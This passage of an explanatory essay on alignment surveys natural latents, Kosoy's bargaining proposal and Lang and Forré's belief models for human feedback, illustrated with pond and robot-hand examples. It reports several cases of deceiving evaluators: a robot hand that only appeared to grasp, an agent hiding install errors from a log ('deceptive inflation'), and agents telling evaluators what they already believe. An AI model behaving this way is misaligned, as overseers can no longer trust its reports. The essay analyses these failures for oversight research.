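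Like Demski, Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's utility according to the user's beliefs. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Cartesian agents might not, because each could suspect that it was in a simulation built around its own experiences. If Alice and Bob were both physicalists and Alice watched Bob closely, anyone simulating her would have to simulate him too, so Alice and Bob would take the possibility of a simulation about equally seriously. The conjecture is unproven, and it applies to a person and an AI only if the person is a physicalist.

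The AI again needs a common scale, because it adds up the utilities of different possible users. Kosoy suggests a further step, in which the possible users bargain over a better policy, with the AI's first choice as the default. Nash bargaining selects the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the default, so once the default is fixed, changing the units of one user's utility does not change the outcome.

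The default, however, depends on the units of the utilities. In the earlier example of two plans for the pond, adding up the utilities selects the chemical treatment. The owner who cares only about oxygen already considers this the best plan, so no bargain can improve on it for both possible owners. If the other owner's utilities are twice as large, adding them up selects the slow replacement of the water, which that owner prefers, so again no bargain can improve on the default for both. Bargaining leaves the AI's choice unchanged in both cases, so the choice still depends on the scale of the utilities.

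## Finding variables that different models share

Kosoy's physicalism expresses every agent's values in a single ontology. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prefer not to prescribe one. They look for hidden variables that any good model of the same surroundings must contain, so that a user and an AI could refer to the same thing even if their models differ.

### The pointers problem

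People value trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. People also care about the actual state of these things, not their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. He might never find out if someone removed the plaque just before launch, but he would still care whether it was there.

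An AI that ignored the difference between the state of the world and a person's estimate of it could do great harm. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. Some of those worlds contain a genocide that appears in few of the pictures. The AI may conclude that the person objects to mass graves only when they are reported in the news.

But the "actual state" has to be the state of something outside the person's head, and the variable they care about may not match anything there or in the AI's model. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to a latent variable, and to say what "correspond" means.

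One commenter replied that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still produce a design with side effects he won't notice until he has pressed the button. Someone has to identify the right variables before they can train the AI to care about them. The commenter thought finding the variables and making the AI care about them were separate problems. That seems right, and Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics addresses only how to find the variables.

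### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Suppose a user and an AI both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, and give every pair of values the same probability. Their models may still explain those observables with quite different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a hidden variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
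- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

An earlier essay with the same title, *Natural Latents* (2024), gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones, and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Both pictures show the green lines, and once those are known, neither picture gives any more information about the other. The green lines are therefore a natural latent. The standard physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, distant portions give little further information about each other.

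The main theorem assumes that the two agents agree on the distribution of the observables and that each agent's hidden variable mediates between them. The user's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whatever variable the AI uses, if and only if the user's variable is a natural latent. In one direction, the proof is short:

1. Since Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the AI's model can calculate Λ too. The models agree about the observables, so the two calculations always match in the AI's model as well.
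2. Fix the AI's hidden variable at some value. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they never vary. Each value of the AI's variable therefore allows only one value of Λ.

In the other direction, the AI could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for any connection between X₁ and X₂. Λ must then be a function of X₁. The AI could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ as well.

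The proof never uses the assumption that the user's own variable mediates. Redundancy guarantees the translation. Mediation ensures that the variable captures everything the observables share; without it, a constant would qualify. If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each variable determines the other.

This would reduce the need for uncertainty about the user's ontology. An AI might consider a dozen candidate ontologies that each make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and fully explain the connection between them. If the user's values depend only on a redundant variable, every candidate determines that variable, so the AI can serve the user without knowing which candidate is correct. The user can also check for redundancy using only their own model, without looking inside the AI.

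### A coin seen through two batches of flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem has an approximate form. H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once X is known. If H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε, and the AI's variable mediates to within δ bits, then the uncertainty about Λ given the AI's variable is at most δ + 2ε.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, except when the coin is almost fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the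 majority to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful proof halves this to 0.058.

So an agent that thinks in terms of bias can almost always work out what another agent means by "mostly heads". But the majority isn't a natural latent, because two batches with the same majority still have a lot in common. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total, and a finer description of the first batch captures more of it:

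| Description of the first batch | Uncertainty about it after seeing the second batch (bits) | Information the batches still share once it is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, by tenths (0–10%, 10–20%, …) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

A natural latent would need small numbers in both columns. The bias itself mediates perfectly, but no finite batch reveals it exactly. Longer batches don't remove the trade-off, because they also reveal finer differences in bias.

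Wentworth and Lorell nonetheless list the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent. That example fits better with a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy, which requires only that X₂ add nothing about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa. For the coin, a second batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The looser version gives weaker guarantees about translation. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a strict natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, but according to a note on the online version of *Natural Latents*, the proof has a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

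### Two photographs of a pond

The conditions can fail much more badly. Suppose half of all ponds are healthy, and someone photographs each pond once from the north bank and once from the south. As in the original pond model, each photograph shows a clear surface with probability 0.9 if the pond is healthy and 0.4 if it is sick, independently of the other photograph. Health mediates, but it isn't redundant, because one photograph only reduces the owner's uncertainty about the pond's health from 1 bit to 0.79 bits.

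An AI could make the same predictions with a different hidden variable. In its model, 80% of ponds are "calm" and show a clear surface with probability 0.775, while the other 20% are "stirred" and do so with probability 0.15. In both models, a single photograph is clear with probability 0.65, and both photographs of a pond are clear with probability 0.485. But no function of the AI's variable gives the owner's, because 50% of ponds are "healthy" and the AI's variable only divides them 80/20.

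Taking more pictures solves the problem. Suppose the photographer takes twenty from each bank while the pond's health stays the same, and that the pictures are independent given the pond's health. Either set then leaves only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the pond is healthy, so any hidden variable that explains the connection between the sets determines the pond's health to within about 0.04 bits. The model with calm and stirred ponds is no longer an alternative, because it makes wrong predictions about sets of pictures. Further pictures make both errors smaller because health, unlike the coin's bias, takes only two values here.

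*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates natural latents to two older quantities from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that can be determined exactly from either observable alone. Wyner common information is the least information a variable must contain for the observables to be independent once that variable is known. An exact natural latent exists only when the two quantities are equal, which they usually aren't. For two Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.9, Gács–Körner common information is 0 and Wyner common information is about 2.1 bits. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), even one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Practical use of the theory therefore depends on how large the errors are in a particular case.

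### Agreement with a better-informed AI

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the user and the AI to make the same predictions about the observables, and a superhuman AI is useful partly because its predictions are better than the user's.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by Wentworth and Lorell, shows that two agents can have similar models, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and still have very different natural latents. In its example, the agents consider two random strings, each a million bits long. One agent is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, while the other is almost certain that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. The divergence between them is only about 50 bits, since 50 bits of evidence would convert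 either agent to the other's view. But the whole string is a natural latent for the agent that expects a copy, while the agent that expects unrelated strings needs no latent at all. The two choices therefore differ by a million bits, even though each is accurate to about a billionth of a bit.

Some commenters doubted that this was a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and perhaps it should. That is a fair defence of the agents, but it doesn't help someone whose goal has to survive the change. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for one way of constructing latents, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre. Their *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) considers idealised reasoners that favour short programs. In its example, a customer and a bartender in a foreign country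 agree on what counts as "one of those" drinks. Wentworth regards this version as a partial workaround, though a commenter objected that it assumes both parties see the same data.

More practically, the agents need to agree only about the observables in question. The pond's owner and an AI with an oxygen probe may predict photographs equally well, even if the owner can't predict the probe's readings. The theorem then applies to the photographs, but not to domains where the AI knows far more than the user, which are where the user most needs its help.

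Language models raise a further difficulty because a latent is natural only relative to an environment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) points out that these models have mostly observed human text, not the physical world. A model could therefore predict what people write about ponds very accurately even if its variables didn't match the ones a person uses to predict the ponds themselves.

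Even with perfect agreement, the theorem shows only that a function exists. If the AI's hidden variables describe every molecule in the pond, the pond's health may be a function of them that nobody can find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Are the things people value natural?

The plaque does better on this test than one might expect, because the theorem's observables are variables that both models predict, and nobody has to measure them. A photograph of the plaque and a rubbing of it would each show whether Wentworth's name was there, even if nobody makes either. The name's presence is therefore redundant, and an AI whose model explains why photographs and rubbings agree must be able to represent it. The AI can aim for an engraved plaque that neither party will ever see again, as long as both predict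 the same results for inspections that never happen.

This works because an engraving would leave several traces that someone could find. Wentworth also wants people to be happy and not merely to smile, and it is less clear which separate observations would each be enough to establish that. One commenter on the 2025 paper saw how an AI's latents could be used to estimate the ones a human cares about, but thought the main remaining obstacle was that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

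*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples while very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a list of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. Readers added harder ones, including chairs and honesty. Chairs vary widely in shape and may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. A human who sets out poisoned ant bait deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. If honesty applies only between rough equals, a superintelligent AI might have little use for the concept in its dealings with humans.

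Critics of the wider research programme argue that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural for human minds but not for minds built differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, takes a stronger view. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky mostly expects AIs to use ontologies fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth disagrees, but gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

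The evidence offered for shared concepts comes from three sources. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that humans can interpret. Researchers can also graft or merge parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. These findings make it plausible that many concepts are shared, but none of them tests mediation or redundancy, and the word-learning evidence compares only babies and parents, who have the same kind of brain. The evidence is strongest for everyday objects and weakest for the abstract things that many human values concern.

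Wentworth and Lorell regard the theory as unfinished. *The Plan* (2025) updates their long-term plan, which is to understand abstraction well enough to find a suitable target among an AI's internal concepts, then redirect the AI's search towards it. They worked mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024, but have since turned to finding the next step. One line of work studies which summaries of physical systems stay informative. In a gas, for example, chaos wipes out almost all information except the energy, volume and number of particles. The other line, which is much less developed, looks for general laws about how trained networks represent patterns in their environment. The existing theory helps identify which information matters at a distance, but does much less to explain how a mind would represent it or what laws would connect the resulting variables.

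### Should the AI look for a correspondence at all?

Demski, whose work on pointers had influenced Wentworth's, welcomed *The Pointers Problem* but objected to the kind of solution it seemed to call for. He argued that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because the user has preferences about how to handle a mismatch between models. In his view, a user shouldn't want the AI to just find a correspondence and apply it, particularly if the AI then combines the user's utilities with beliefs the user doesn't trust. People constantly revise their own ontologies, and Demski wants the AI to learn which ways of revising them people would endorse.

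Wentworth replied that Demski had combined several separate claims. He disagreed with the claim that there is probably no general way to find correspondences. Some cases clearly have no answer, but he expected there to be a method that reports an error for these instead of returning a false match. He thought such errors might be fairly rare. He accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle them and that other parts of the scheme could also be slightly wrong, so the best solution would still need the philosophical work Demski had in mind.

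Redundancy could supply part of the error report Wentworth wants. If the user's own model implies that no two separate observations would each reveal a variable, the AI knows that it has no guaranteed translation for that variable. But a successful translation doesn't answer Demski's objection. Suppose a pond's owner has always judged it healthy by its lively fish or its thriving plants. Either sign reliably reveals whether the pond has enough oxygen, but neither is affected by a toxin. The AI can then match "healthy" to "enough oxygen" almost perfectly, yet an owner who learns about the toxin may not want the AI to act on that match.

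## Modelling the features and beliefs behind human feedback

An owner who calls a pond healthy because the fish look lively is reporting a belief that may be wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on similar judgements. People score or compare examples of an AI's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the AI learns to maximise that reward. The standard method treats each answer as a judgement of what the AI did, whereas Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a judgement of what the person thinks the AI did. They model the features of behaviour that the person cares about and how the person infers those features from what they see. Of the existing approaches, theirs comes closest to a model of a hidden human ontology that a developer could fit to data.

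### Feedback from people who can't see everything

In OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences*, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper that Lang worked on, gave a formal account of such failures. Its evaluator sees a sequence of observations o and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of states s that could have produced it. The evaluator then scores o by the average return of those state sequences, weighted by these probabilities. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can redirect its error messages away from the log. If the log ends after a driver installs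 correctly, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent stopped there or tried the next step, failed and hid the error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely. The silent log scores −1 and a log that shows the error scores −5, so training on these scores teaches the agent to hide its errors. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. It also describes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent trained on feedback taken at face value must do at least one of these. A post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, traces the concern to the robot hand, whose evaluators saw it from only one angle.

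Making the agent more capable doesn't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that reports whether some code is correct to an evaluator who may be unable to observe the truth. The paper proves that if the evaluator's feedback contains errors and the agent can learn how they arise, a robustly capable agent will generalise in an undesirable way, because it is rewarded more for telling the evaluator what they already believe than for telling them the truth.

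The 2024 paper also showed that a designer who knows B can sometimes correct the feedback completely. But B is a distribution over sequences of the environment's states, so the evaluator has to think in terms of those states. Lang and Forré's theory removes this requirement.

### Features, beliefs and scores

A trajectory ξ is a complete record of what happened, and an observation o is what the person saw of it. A *human belief model* has the following parts:

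- a set Ω of features that the person can care about;
- a function λ that gives each trajectory a vector λ(ξ), which lists the strength of each feature in it;
- a function ε that gives each observation a vector ε(o), which lists the strengths that the person thinks it shows.

The person's values are a reward R(ω) for each feature ω. The return of a trajectory and the score of an observation are then

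G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) R(ω)

where both sums run over the features. The person cares about G, but their feedback depends on G_O. If they compare observations instead of scoring them, the usual assumption is that they prefer o to o′ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = G_O(o) − G_O(o′). Enough comparisons then determine every score up to an added constant.

Lang and Forré call λ an ontology, a narrower use of the word than Kosoy's, because λ specifies which features a trajectory has but not how the world changes. A POMDP with a reward function can still supply a belief model. The features are its states, and the strength of each is the number of steps the trajectory spends in it, with later steps discounted if necessary. The evaluator from the 2024 paper fits this model too, since ε(o) can be the average of λ(s) under B(s | o). But ε doesn't have to come from probabilities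 over trajectories. For example, a pond's owner can believe the fish are well without being able to describe any complete state of the water in which this would be true.

### What the robot hand leaves open

The robot hand needs only two features, "grasped" and "merely in front". In this invented version, the person gives a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the second:

| | Grasped | Merely in front | Return or score |
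|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory: a real grasp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trajectory: hand in front of the ball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary video of either | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Video of hand in front, with white lines | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows come from λ and the last two from ε. A visible failure, such as dropping the ball, has neither feature and scores 0. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

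Taken at face value, the ordinary videos give both trajectories a value of 0.9. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp the ball and 95% of its attempts to put its hand in front of it. The expected score is then 0.54 for trying to grasp the ball and 0.855 for trying to put the hand in front, so the robot learns to put its hand in front of the ball. The true expected returns are 0.6 for trying to grasp the ball and 0 for trying to put the hand in front.

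Now suppose the designer knows ε but has feedback only on ordinary videos. If r₁ is the reward for "grasped" and r₂ is the reward for "merely in front", the feedback implies that 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂ = 0.9. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.9 and 0.9, or 0 and 9. The last pair would describe a person who wants the hand merely in front of the ball so badly that they give a high score for a 10% chance of it. The designer knows that the person can be fooled, but still can't tell which of the two things the person wanted.

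The white lines give a second equation, 0.2r₁ + 0.8r₂ = 0.2, and only r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 satisfy both. The designer can therefore work out exactly what the person values from the two scores, even though the person was never certain what either video showed. The designer can then use these rewards for trajectories filmed without lines, as long as the AI knows what the hand really did. OpenAI's remedy was to give people a better view. Lang and Forré's method also gets information from the feedback people gave while being fooled.

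### Complete models

Feedback cannot distinguish two reward functions that give every observation the same score. This doesn't matter if they also give every trajectory the same return. For example, if two features always occur together, and the person always expects them in equal strength, only the sum of their rewards affects the scores and returns. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns, even if some individual rewards remain undetermined.

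For a finite set of features, a model is complete exactly when every trajectory's vector λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the belief vectors ε(o). The weights can be negative. A real grasp, for instance, is 8/7 of the ordinary video's vector minus 1/7 of the vector for the video with lines:

8/7 × (0.9, 0.1) − 1/7 × (0.2, 0.8) = (1, 0)

Applying the same weights to the scores gives the return, 8/7 × 0.9 − 1/7 × 0.2 = 1. So the AI can infer the value of a situation that the person was never confident they were seeing, provided the scores are exact.

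Real scores contain errors, and completeness offers little protection against them. In both videos the two strengths add up to 1, so the difference between the rewards is the difference between the scores divided by the difference in how strongly the person believes the ball is grasped. With the white lines, this is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. If the designer overestimates the second score by 0.12, the reward difference is still 0.83. With faint lines, the person's belief in a grasp might fall only from 0.9 to 0.8. The model would still be complete, but the same error would make the reward difference −0.2, and the robot would go back to putting its hand in front of the ball.

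### Covering a model that nobody knows

A designer usually doesn't know the person's features or beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model, with features Ω̂ and functions λ̂ and ε̂, can replace the true one. The different model *covers* the true model if every reward function on the person's features has a counterpart on Ω̂ that gives the same return to every trajectory and the same score to every observation.

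A complete model that covers the true one provably recovers the correct returns. Because the model covers the true one, some reward function on Ω̂ reproduces both the person's feedback and their returns. Any other reward function that reproduces the feedback must give the same returns, because the model is complete. The AI can therefore use any reward function that fits the feedback, without learning the person's own features.

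A covering model could also replace a prior over ontologies, because if one model covers every candidate, the AI doesn't have to decide which candidate is right. Values become easier to compare across the candidates too, since all of them have to reproduce the same feedback and so share the units of its scores. The rewards in Kosoy's candidate POMDPs aren't linked in this way.

However, the features that help a model cover others can also make it incomplete. In an extreme case, a model could have a separate feature for every trajectory and every observation. It covers any model, since the designer can give each trajectory and each observation whatever value the true model gives it. But because the designer can choose these values freely, they can't infer anything about the returns of the trajectories from the scores of the observations.

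A designer can check completeness by calculation, because it depends only on the designer's own model. Covering is harder to check because the true model is unknown. If no reward function on Ω̂ reproduces the feedback, the model doesn't cover the true one, but a perfect fit doesn't prove that it does. Suppose a person wants the hand in front of the ball, with a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, but misreads both videos. Their belief that the hand is in front is 0.9 for the ordinary video and 0.2 for the video with lines, so the scores are again 0.9 and 0.2. A designer who adopted this model would have a complete model and a perfect fit, but would get both returns backwards. Only outside knowledge about how people see videos can rule this model out.

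### Linear ontology translations

A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ that turns strengths of the designer's features into strengths of the person's. For every trajectory and every observation, it must satisfy

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o)

Lang and Forré prove that a model covers the true one if such a translation exists. In the proof, the reward for each of the designer's features is a sum of the rewards for the person's features, weighted by how much the designer's feature contributes to each. The converse also holds for finite sets of features. If the model covers the true one, a reward of 1 for one of the person's features and 0 for the rest has a counterpart on Ω̂, and this counterpart is a row of Ψ.

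In an appendix, Lang and Forré define a category of belief models whose morphisms are linear maps of this kind. A linear ontology translation preserves the features of each trajectory and the features that the person thinks each observation shows. It does not take into account how the world changes, whereas a morphism of POMDPs has to preserve transition and observation probabilities.

The biologist's pond shows why this can be an advantage. If clean and toxic water keep their oxygen with different probabilities, no morphism of POMDPs can merge them into "healthy". A linear translation can still count "healthy days" by adding the days with clean, well-oxygenated water to the days with toxic, well-oxygenated water. The owner's reward then applies to the biologist's model. However, a morphism of POMDPs doesn't make a model cover the true one, because it doesn't involve the person's beliefs.

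The two categories also differ in which models count as the same. An isomorphism of POMDPs only renames states, whereas an isomorphism of belief models can mix features together. For example, the designer could replace "grasped" and "merely in front" with their sum and their difference without changing anything that matters to the theory. A feature in this sense is a coordinate, and the person may not have a word for it.

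Symmetries can leave it unclear which state of a POMDP a person means by "healthy". They cause less trouble for belief models. If a belief model's trajectory vectors span the whole space of strengths, its only automorphism is the identity, because an automorphism must leave each of those vectors unchanged. But this is partly because the theory assumes that λ is fixed on actual trajectories, and finding out which trajectories count as healthy is the hard part of interpreting a user's ontology.

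### Features that ignore a symmetry

A designer who knows what a person ignores can use fewer features. Lang and Forré work through a case in which the features ignore a symmetry. To illustrate this with the robot hand, suppose the ball can be on the left or right of the table and the person doesn't care which. A detailed model has four features, one for each combination of side and hand position, while a simpler model has the original two. To translate from the detailed model to the simpler one, the designer adds the left and right strengths for each hand position.

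Both models cover the true one. But suppose people have given feedback only on two videos of the left side, one ordinary and one with white lines. The detailed model is then incomplete, because this feedback leaves the rewards for the two features on the right completely undetermined. The simpler model is complete, because it gives a grasp on the right the same vector as a grasp on the left, so the feedback already gives both a return of 1.

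The simpler model requires the person's values to be symmetric, but not their beliefs. A shadow on the right might make the same hand position look less like a grasp, and ε̂ can represent this by giving the two videos different vectors. But if a grasp on the right might knock over a glass, the person may value the two grasps differently, and then the simpler model no longer covers the true one.

Sometimes an incomplete model has no such symmetry to remove. Suppose an AI distinguishes clean, toxic and low-oxygen ponds, but its owner has never thought about toxin. Every belief vector that the AI attributes to the owner has a 0 for "toxic". If the owner would count any well-oxygenated pond as healthy, the AI's model covers the owner's, but it isn't complete, because no feedback from this owner constrains the reward of a toxic pond. The AI could get a complete model by merging "toxic" with "clean",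 but it would then be deciding on the owner's behalf that toxin doesn't matter.

### Taking the features from a foundation model

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as the models behind current chatbots. Lang and Forré propose using its internal representations to build a covering model. The hope is that a sufficiently capable network already represents anything an evaluator might have in mind, along with much else. In outline, a developer would:

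1. Show the network the complete trajectory, including the parts the evaluator can't see, and use its internal activations as λ̂(ξ).
2. Get the network to represent what the evaluator would believe after seeing only o, and use those activations as ε̂(o).
3. Fit a linear reward function that predicts the evaluator's feedback from ε̂(o).
4. Apply this reward function to λ̂(ξ), and train the AI on the result.

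An ordinary reward model is also often a linear function of a network's activations, but developers train it and use it on the same kind of input. Here they would train the function on the evaluator's presumed view of events and use it on the events themselves.

The proposal works only if the person's features are linear functions of the activations. Research with sparse autoencoders makes this more plausible. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a foundation model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, by adding together one fixed direction for each active feature. Many of these features correspond to concepts that people recognise, which suggests that foundation models often represent human concepts as directions in activation space. But researchers can most easily recognise concepts they already have words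 for, so this evidence is weaker for other things a person might value.

Translation also requires the network to have compatible directions for "the ball is grasped" and "the evaluator believes the ball is grasped", not just a direction for each, because the same matrix Ψ has to work on λ̂ and ε̂. If the directions were unrelated, a reward fitted to the evaluator's beliefs would be meaningless when applied to the facts.

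*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025) examined how language models represent other people's beliefs by checking what could be read from their activations. Larger models and fine-tuned models had substantially better representations, and control tasks indicated that the representations were not just accidental correlations. Targeted edits to the activations could also correct a model's mistakes about what someone believed. These results support the second step of the proposal, since the network seems to contain the information needed for ε̂.

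However, the representations were brittle when the wording of the prompt changed. In the robot hand example, if a new prompt raised the estimate of the evaluator's belief in a grasp from 0.2 to 0.8 for the video with lines, the fitted difference between the rewards would rise from 1 to 7. If it raised the estimate to 0.95, the difference would be −14, and the AI would conclude that the person wanted the hand in front of the ball. A developer would at least have to check that different wordings lead to the same reward.

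There is also reason to doubt the first step. Foundation models trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when researchers adapted the models to new physics tasks. The models behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. So a network that predicts trajectories accurately may lack a feature a person would use to describe them.

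Completeness could be the greater obstacle. If the trajectories' vectors span a space of a million dimensions, a complete model needs feedback on at least a million observations with linearly independent belief vectors. A developer with less feedback could choose the simplest reward function that fits, but the theory's guarantee would no longer apply. A direct test of the whole proposal would need evaluators who are sometimes fooled and a record of what really happened. For example, a developer could film the robot hand with a second camera that the evaluators never see, fit a reward function to their feedback, and check whether the fitted reward function ranks real grasps above fake ones.

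### How well could anyone know the evaluator's beliefs?

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies what a reward learner gains by modelling beliefs. A clear surface is weaker evidence of the pond's condition if the caretaker has just skimmed it. A reward model that considers only the present observation must value the clear surface the same in both cases, but one that uses exact beliefs can distinguish them. With estimated beliefs, the improvement depends on the accuracy of the estimates and the available preference data, and the paper derives a bound on the final error. However, these beliefs come from a model of the environment, whereas Lang and Forré need the beliefs a person actually holds, which may be mistaken.

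A person's feedback can also depend on things that aren't in the observation. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of someone comparing two partial paths who prefers the one that would be better if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. The trained agent isn't that capable, so the preference leads to a worse policy. In the paper's human study, priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences. A single function ε of the observation can't describe the feedback of groups primed differently. A designer could count what people have been told as part of the observation, but would then need to know which of the many things people have heard affect their answers.

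*Confirmation Bias* (2026), which is also relevant to covering, reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods help people check the answers of AI models more capable than they are. The evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. If evaluators rely on a feature that the foundation model doesn't represent, its features can't cover theirs. According to the paper, people's advantage will probably shrink as models improve, so this gap should shrink too. The paper also warns that human biases can cause systematic errors, and a better model doesn't remove those from the feedback.

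A belief model can at least correct errors that are systematic. If people always mistake a hand in front of the ball for a grasp, ε̂ can include the mistake. To interpret evaluators' feedback, a designer would therefore need to know the same regularity that lets an agent exploit them in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The agent can discover it by trial and error, since it only has to find out what earns a high score, but the designer has to know what the evaluators believed, which can't be inferred from their scores alone.

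### Linear values and a finite list of features

The theory also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. Suppose an owner values a pond at 1 if it has enough oxygen and no toxin, and at 0 otherwise. If the features are "enough oxygen" and "no toxin", each must have a reward of 0, because either alone is worthless, but the two rewards must add up to 1. The designer can solve this by adding a third feature, "both". The belief function must then specify the strength of "both" separately, because an owner who is 50% sure of each condition might be anywhere from 0 to 50% sure that both hold.

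With enough combined features, a finite model can represent any values over a finite number of trajectories, so linearity in the features isn't a serious restriction by itself. However, each new feature may require more feedback before the model is complete. Linearity in beliefs is a stronger assumption, since it implies that a person who is half sure that a grasp succeeded gives half the score they would give if certain. Someone who strongly dislikes being fooled might give much less, and the AI would mistake that caution for part of what they value.

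A finite list of features also describes a person only at one time. After reading the biologist's report, the owner has a new concept, toxin, and may form different beliefs when they see a clear surface. The designer would need one belief function for feedback given before the report and another for feedback given after it, with a set of features that covers both. If no single reward function then fits all the feedback, either the model is missing something or the owner's values have changed.

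## How much of a hidden ontology can be learned from behaviour and answers

An AI can look for its user's ontology by studying the world that the ontology describes and what the user does and says. Both kinds of evidence leave gaps that more data doesn't fill.

### Two models of one pond

Suppose nobody treats the pond. In the original model it is healthy or sick. A second model adds a third condition, "middling". The table gives the chance of each condition and surface tomorrow:

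| Pond today | Healthy, clear | Healthy, green | Middling, clear | Middling, green | Sick, clear | Sick, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state model: healthy | 0.72 | 0.08 | – | – | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Two-state model: sick | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Three-state model: healthy | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Three-state model: middling | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Three-state model: sick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

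The row for a middling pond is the average of the two rows in the two-state model, so a middling pond behaves exactly like one with an equal chance of being healthy or sick. If the pond starts healthy, both models assign a probability of 0.80 to a clear surface tomorrow and 0.608 to two clear days in a row, and they agree about every longer sequence too. Yet neither model is a simplification of the other. A middling pond has a 0.60 chance of being clear tomorrow, compared with 0.80 for a healthy pond and 0.40 for a sick one, so no morphism can merge it with either.

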